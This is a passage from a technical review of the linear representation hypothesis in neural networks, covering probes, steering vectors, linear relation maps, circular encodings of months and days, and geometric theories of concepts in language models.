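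A probe's result also depends on how one describes the attribute. Lee and colleagues give the example of OthelloGPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and studied by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023. Probes trained to tell black discs from white ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's were right 99% of the time at the fourth of seven layers. A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the current player and which colour that player has. If we code both as +1 or −1, the disc's colour is their product, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce. This example supports Lee and colleagues' view that every claim of linearity should name the model, the layer, the attribute and the data.

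### The definition by Park, Choe and Veitch

Park and colleagues gave the hypothesis a formal definition for attributes with two values, such as male and female. Take all pairs of words $(y_0,y_1)$ that differ only in an attribute $W$, such as *king* and *queen* or *roi* and *reine*. A vector $\bar r_W$ represents the attribute among the read-out vectors if, for every such pair,

$$r(y_1)-r(y_0)=\alpha\,\bar r_W,\qquad \alpha>0$$

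The number α may differ from pair to pair, so the offsets must be parallel but needn't be equally long. Taking the dot product with a final activation $h(x)$ gives

$$\log\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=\alpha\,h(x)\cdot\bar r_W$$

A single direction is therefore enough to read gender from any final activation, whether the next word is English or French. So parallel offsets among the read-out vectors imply the first claim in the table.

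Steering needs a second vector, because it changes the activation. Park and colleagues compare texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". A vector $\bar h_W$ represents the attribute among the activations if $h(x_1)-h(x_0)$ is a positive multiple of it whenever $x_1$ makes $W$ more likely than $x_0$ does and affects no separable attribute. They prove that this vector satisfies

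$$\bar h_W\cdot\bar r_W>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\bar h_W\cdot\bar r_Z=0$$

for every separable attribute $Z$. Adding it to an activation raises the odds of *queen* over *king* and leaves the odds of French over English as they were.

The two vectors can point in different directions. Suppose the read-out direction is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for French. Steering with (1, 0) raises the score for female by 1, but it also raises the score for French by 1. Steering with (1, −1) raises the score for female by 1 and leaves the score for French unchanged. The causal inner product amounts to choosing coordinates in which the read-out and steering directions coincide. A trained probe may find a third direction. If French texts were mostly about men, the probe could use signs of French as evidence of maleness, which the definition's word pairs don't allow.

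Lee and colleagues' overview reports that Park and colleagues found directions in LLaMA-2 for gender, translation, word endings, plurals and country-capital pairs, but not for part-whole relations. Offsets between static word vectors had also worked well for word endings and badly for part-whole relations.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical explanation for linear structure in the last layer, tracing it to training with softmax and cross-entropy. But experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering vectors for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

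### Arithmetic with faces

An early test outside language used images. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala trained a network that turns a vector of random numbers into an image. They averaged three vectors that produced smiling women, and did the same for women and for men with neutral expressions. The network then turned *smiling woman* minus *neutral woman* plus *neutral man* into images of smiling men. The results were unstable when they used a single vector for each kind of face. Mikolov and colleagues had similarly found that averaging ten word pairs gave better offsets than using one pair.

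This test avoids one flaw of word analogies, where a close neighbour of the starting word can pass as the answer. The network draws a new picture from the vector instead of choosing from a vocabulary. The starting vector produced a neutral face, so the smile must come from the offset. But the evidence is a few pictures that the researchers judged by eye, with no score.

More recent work on image networks has tested whether attributes can be read from the network more carefully than it has tested vector arithmetic. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 test by Reizinger and colleagues on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Linear decoders on the second-to-last layer predicted attributes that people had marked in the photographs, such as an object's size or position, significantly better than chance. Lee and colleagues also count FluxSpace, an editing method for newer image generators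 that Dalva and colleagues published in 2025, among the methods that assume linear directions.

### Addition inside a transformer

Each layer of a transformer adds two updates to a token's current vector $h$. One comes from the attention mechanism, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other comes from a feedforward network, which works on that token's vector alone. Because this addition is built into the architecture, it isn't evidence that the network uses the same vector for every instance of a relation. A feedforward network could add one vector to get from Poland to Warsaw and an unrelated one to get from China to Beijing.

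Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, report that language models sometimes use a simpler mechanism. They gave models of 124 million to 176 billion parameters a few examples of a relation in the prompt, then asked them to apply it to a new word. For capital cities, past tenses and changing words to upper case, a key part of the mechanism reduced to a simple additive update, usually from the feedforward networks.

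*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) later looked for a larger structure in a newer model, Llama-3.1 70B. The researchers extracted a subspace from the model's activations for tasks such as country to capital, landmark to country, and antonyms. They removed the subspace in some runs and kept only the subspace in others, and compared the effects with those of a random subspace of the same size. Unlike a probe, this design tests whether the model uses the subspace. But a subspace with several dimensions can hold many different offsets, so even a clear effect would support a weaker claim than that of Merullo and colleagues. Antonyms illustrate the difference, because they can't have a constant offset.

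### Linear maps for 47 relations

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested the claim about linear maps most directly. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the vector at the last token of the name in some middle layer, and $o$ the last-layer vector from which the model predicts *trumpet*. The layers in between compute $o=F(s)$, and $F$ is far from linear. Near any one subject $s_0$, however, it has a tangent:

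$$F(s)\approx F(s_0)+W(s-s_0)$$

Here $W$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each coordinate of $o$ changes in response to a small change in each coordinate of $s$. Hernandez and colleagues averaged $W$ and the constant term $b$ over eight examples. They also multiplied $W$ by a number greater than 1, chosen once per model, because the linear approximations gave the right direction of change but underestimated its size. If $F$ curves strongly from one musician to the next, a map built from eight musicians should fail on a ninth.

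Hernandez and colleagues collected 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, from the sport an athlete plays to the colour of a fruit, and kept the facts that the language model GPT-J got right. They counted the map as correct for a new subject if its top prediction matched the first token of GPT-J's answer. For 48% of the relations, the map recovered the answers for a majority of subjects. The worst case was the relation from a company to its chief executive. GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies, but none of the linear methods matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The map generally did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

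They also tried a constant offset, $o=s+b$, which did clearly worse than the map. The comparison is a little unfair to offsets, because $s$ and $o$ come from different layers and the network may change its coordinates in between. But it does show that getting from a subject to the next-word prediction usually takes more than adding a constant vector.

To test whether GPT-J uses these maps, the researchers inverted them. If a map is right, solving $W\Delta s=o'-o$ gives the change $\Delta s$ that should turn the answer *trumpet* into *guitar*, where $o'$ comes from the prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens. They added $\Delta s$ to the vector for Miles Davis and checked whether GPT-J now predicted *guitar*. Across relations, the success of these edits correlated at 0.84 with the accuracy of the maps. For almost every relation, edits succeeded more often than the maps' predictions, so a map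 can be accurate enough to change an answer but not to predict one.

The map's accuracy also depended on the layer. For "plays the sport of", the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then its accuracy collapsed. The collapse didn't happen when the prompt listed athletes followed directly by their sports. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers discard facts about the current word and keep information that predicts the next one. That would explain the exception, because in that prompt the sport is the next word.

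These maps can also decode facts from a model's encodings, and they often recover the true answer when the model outputs a false one. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and let it complete the sentence a third time. On 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J's top answer was the true one 2% of the time. Applying the relation's map to the encoding of the subject, such as *England*, gave the true answer 54% of the time and put it among the top three 71% of the time.

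### What later studies changed

Merullo and colleagues studied in 2025 why some relations have linear maps and others don't. Lee and colleagues report that Merullo's team found, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, that maps tend to exist when the subject and answer often occur together in the training text, as countries and capitals do. The maps tend to fail for rare combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. This fits the results for static vectors, whose offsets worked much better for capitals than for rarely mentioned currencies. This is only a correlation, and Lee and colleagues note that nobody knows whether frequency causes the linearity.

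*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) revises one negative result. Hernandez and colleagues had found no linear map from a subject to the read-out vector of its answer. The later paper trained probes on far more examples of each relation and tested them on subjects outside the training set, ranking the answer among all the tokens in the vocabulary. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right token comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on:

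| Subjects | Mean reciprocal rank at the best layer |
|---|---|
| People | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.44 |

The probes did much better than chance, which would rank the right answer first about once in 100,000 tries, and better than always guessing the most common answer. So the earlier failure was at least partly due to the method. But Hernandez and colleagues had derived their maps from the network's own computation, while these probes were trained on labelled answers. Their success shows that a linear map can recover the information, but not that the network itself uses one.

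*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) dropped the constant $b$ and kept only the matrix. In GPT-J and Llama-7b, $Ws$ did nearly as well as $Ws+b$ for relations between word forms. The paper concludes that the network encodes them by multiplication rather than addition, which seems to contradict what Merullo and colleagues found for past tenses. The two results may be compatible. If all the subject vectors share a coordinate that is always 1, a matrix can use it to add a constant:

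$$\begin{pmatrix}1&b\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}x+b\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Language models' activations often do have a large shared component. A matrix that works without $b$ is therefore weak evidence against addition.

### Why "next month" has no constant offset

Some relations cannot be represented by a constant offset in any network. Suppose that adding the same vector $o$ always takes the encoding of one month to the encoding of the next. Adding it twelve times leads from January back to January, so $12o=0$, and so $o=0$. All twelve months would then have the same encoding.

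A rotation has no such problem. Put the months on a circle like the hours on a clock face, with January at (1, 0) and each later month 30° further round. The matrix

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}\cos 30^\circ&-\sin 30^\circ\\ \sin 30^\circ&\cos 30^\circ\end{pmatrix}$$

takes every month to the next one, and applying it twelve times changes nothing. "Five months later" is $R$ applied five times. Next month is thus a linear map with no constant offset. The step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5), and the step from July to August is its exact opposite, (0.13, −0.5). The parallelogram rule consequently goes wrong. For "January is to February as July is to what?", it leads to (−1.13, 0.5), which is 6° from June and 54° from August.

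Some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found these circles by searching the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that don't break down into separate one-dimensional ones. Using interventions, they also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions that require adding days or months.

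The circle may be only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic in the wild* (2026) that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition. On that account, a model could find the month five months after November by computing 11 + 5 = 16 and subtracting 12, rather than by rotating November 150° around the circle.

Lee and colleagues list other curved encodings:

| Shape | What it encodes | Networks |
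|---|---|---|
| Circle | Days and months | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, LLaMA-3 8B |
| Spiral | The periodic table | LLaMA-3 70B |
| Concentric layers | A token's position in a sequence | A recurrent network |

They are counterexamples to what Lee and colleagues, following Smith (2024), call the strong hypothesis, which is that networks represent all features as directions. The weak hypothesis is that networks represent only some features this way. No counterexample can refute it, because one can always reply that the feature wasn't among those the hypothesis covers.

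### From co-occurrence to circles

The circles also appear in static word vectors, so an explanation needn't involve transformers. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive them from one property of text, which they call translation symmetry. How often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, so March and April occur together as often as September and October.

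Four seasons are enough to see how this produces a circle. Suppose the normalised co-occurrence $M^\star$, the table that word2vec approximately factorises, is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for two neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the table are:

| spring | summer | autumn | winter | Eigenvalue | Separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | nothing |
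| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.0 | spring from autumn |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.0 | summer from winter |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | each season from its neighbours |

The first pattern gives all the seasons the same coordinate. The next two have equal strength and together place the seasons around a circle in calendar order, at (0.71, 0), (0, 0.71), (−0.71, 0) and (0, −0.71). The last pattern shifts the seasons alternately up and down by 0.22.

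The same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced words on a cycle. Each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a table are always waves. They come in pairs, a cosine and a sine of the same frequency, and each pair traces a circle. If co-occurrence fades exponentially with the time between two words, at a rate set by a number σ, the waves that complete $n$ cycles a year have an amplitude proportional to

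$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

The slowest wave is therefore the largest. With σ = 0.5, the second pair has 56% of the first pair's amplitude and the third has 39%. A plot of the two strongest directions shows a circle, and further dimensions show ripples on it. Historical years don't form a cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve with similar ripples for them. Karkada and colleagues found good agreement with these shapes in word vectors from Wikipedia, in text encoders and in the internal encodings of a large language model. The agreement for American states, which are unevenly spaced in two dimensions, was only qualitative.

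They then removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words. In 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, excluding *May*, which they left out of the analysis. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* does the opposite, so seasonal words throughout the vocabulary carry information about the time of year. Adding just a few strongly seasonal words to the months recovered the circle, but adding the number words from *one* to *seventeen* did not. Analogies such as *king* and *queen* still hold without their own co-occurrences for much the same reason.

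The theory otherwise differs from the attribute model, in which each attribute has two values and affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the attribute model, an attribute needs only one coordinate, and changing its value is always the same step. In this theory, the time of year is a single attribute but spreads over many coordinates, and the direction of a step depends on where it starts. The four seasons are too few to tell the two models apart, because they form a square, which is also a parallelogram, and two binary attributes of equal strength would give the same picture. The models can be distinguished with the twelve months, for which they give different shapes.

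The symmetry limits what we can decode by similarity. If no month is special, we can turn the circle through any number of months or reverse its order without changing a distance. Twenty-four labellings of the twelve months therefore fit equally well, and we can't work out which encoding is January from the distances between months alone. We would need departures from the symmetry, or distances to other words such as *ski*.

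The theory concerns static vectors, and Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain the effects of context. In a language model, if the prompt makes clear that *May* is the month and not the verb, the arrangement of the months' representations becomes more circular from layer to layer.

### Categories as polytopes, cells and half-spaces

Pairs such as *king* and *queen* define an attribute by a contrast, but being an animal has no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues extend their theory to such features by giving each one a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. Suppose *animal* is (1, 0, 0), *mammal* is (1, 1, 0) and *bird* is (1, 0, 1). The step from *animal* to *mammal* is then (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to *animal*, as it should be, because learning that an animal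 is a mammal shouldn't make it more or less of an animal. A category with several members, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, becomes a polytope, a shape that generalizes triangles and pyramids, with one corner for each member. Park and colleagues report support for this geometry from more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

But meaningless categories give the same result. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises this objection to both the polytopes and the perpendicular directions in LLaMA-2. Three points that aren't on one line always form a triangle. Similarly, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, up to 4,097 points in general position are always the corners of a polytope, so a random list of words would form one too.

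The perpendicular steps also need a better control. Replace the vector for *animal* with a random vector $u$, and write $m$ for *mammal*. Then

$$(m-u)\cdot u=m\cdot u-\lVert u\rVert^2$$

In high dimensions $m\cdot u$ is close to 0, so the result is approximately $-\lVert u\rVert^2$. Lee and colleagues point out that the random parent fails the perpendicularity test only because its length isn't zero. Shuffling the words, as Nava and Wyart did for their trees, is a fairer comparison.

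Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, define a concept as a region instead. The concept *dog* is the set of all final activations for which *dog* is the top prediction. If token $j$ has the read-out vector $r_j$ and no extra constant, its region consists of the points $z$ at which

$$\lVert z-\tfrac12r_j\rVert^2-\tfrac14\lVert r_j\rVert^2=\lVert z\rVert^2-z\cdot r_j$$

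is smaller than for any other token. The term $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is the same for all tokens, so the smallest value belongs to the highest score. The regions, or cells, have flat walls and no dents, and a plane can therefore separate any two of them.

The linear separability of two single tokens therefore comes from the read-out and is not evidence about training. But whether a plane separates two categories, such as animals and vehicles, does depend on what the network has learned. Ma and Wolfinger treat a category such as *pet* as a union of cells, and unions can interleave. If part of the cell for *car* lies on a straight line between the cells for *cat* and *dog*, no plane can put both animals on one side and the whole cell for *car* on the other.

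*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines concepts by their attributes. Each attribute, such as having feathers or laying eggs, has a direction and a threshold, and the points above the threshold form a half-space. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap. Adding an attribute such as hunting shrinks the region, so the region for *eagle* lies inside the one for *bird*. In this scheme, a hierarchy could arise from directions alone. Xiong reports evidence for it from WordNet in domains such as animals, food and events, but another language model, GPT-4o, supplied the attributes and labelled which words had them. The tests therefore partly compare one model's encodings with another model's labels.

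*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the polytopes alongside other proposed forms, such as circles and ordered sets of vectors for words that span several tokens. It reports that there is no accepted theory of how language models organise meaning.

### Moving along a curve

If encodings lie on a curve, steering by adding a vector can move an activation off it. For example, the seven days of the week might be evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Halfway along the straight path from Monday to Tuesday, the activation is 0.90 from the centre, still close to the circle. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, it is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. A path along the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Adding a vector may therefore work for small changes but produce an activation unlike that of any day for large ones.

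Networks themselves seem to follow such curves in some tasks. Karkada and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues on a language model that has to decide when to start a new line. The model represents counts along a rippled curve and uses the curve's shape in the calculation.

But a curve through known days doesn't show what happens between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), which disputes the ring picture for weekdays, tests this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Combining five degrees of confidence, 21 pairs of days, both orders and 32 endings gives 6,720 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers read the activation at the full stop and compare its position with a fitted ring and the ring's centre. If activations had to stay on the ring, being unsure between Monday and Wednesday could look the same as being sure of Tuesday.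 If they can move inwards, their distance from the centre can vary with confidence, and a decoder that reads only the angle would miss this.

### Is a circle linear after all?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, and that both coordinates in that plane are weighted sums of the activations. A linear probe can also single out any month. For example, the dot product with January's vector is 1 for January, 0.87 for December and February, and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.9 picks out January alone. Engels and colleagues similarly extend the definition of a feature from one dimension to several, while keeping the idea that a network adds features together.

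Karkada and colleagues give this reply some mathematical support. Probes can read the years of historical events and the latitude and longitude of places from language models' encodings, and the theory explains why a few dimensions are enough for a rough reading. A probe approximates the date with a weighted sum of waves, and adding faster waves makes it more accurate. For a cycle with many evenly spaced words, the slowest pair of waves leaves 39% of the variance in the date unexplained, and the slowest five pairs leave 11%. Much of the error occurs around New Year, because the date jumps from the end of its scale to the beginning while the waves change smoothly.

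The reply works for reading concepts and for linear maps, since a rotation is a linear map. It doesn't rescue the constant offset, because twelve equal steps in the same direction can't return to the start in any number of dimensions. It also makes the hypothesis much easier to satisfy, because a weighted sum over enough dimensions can fit almost any labels. In Karkada and colleagues' test on years, the error on the training words fell almost to zero once the probe had as many dimensions as there were training words, but the error on new words peaked at the same point.
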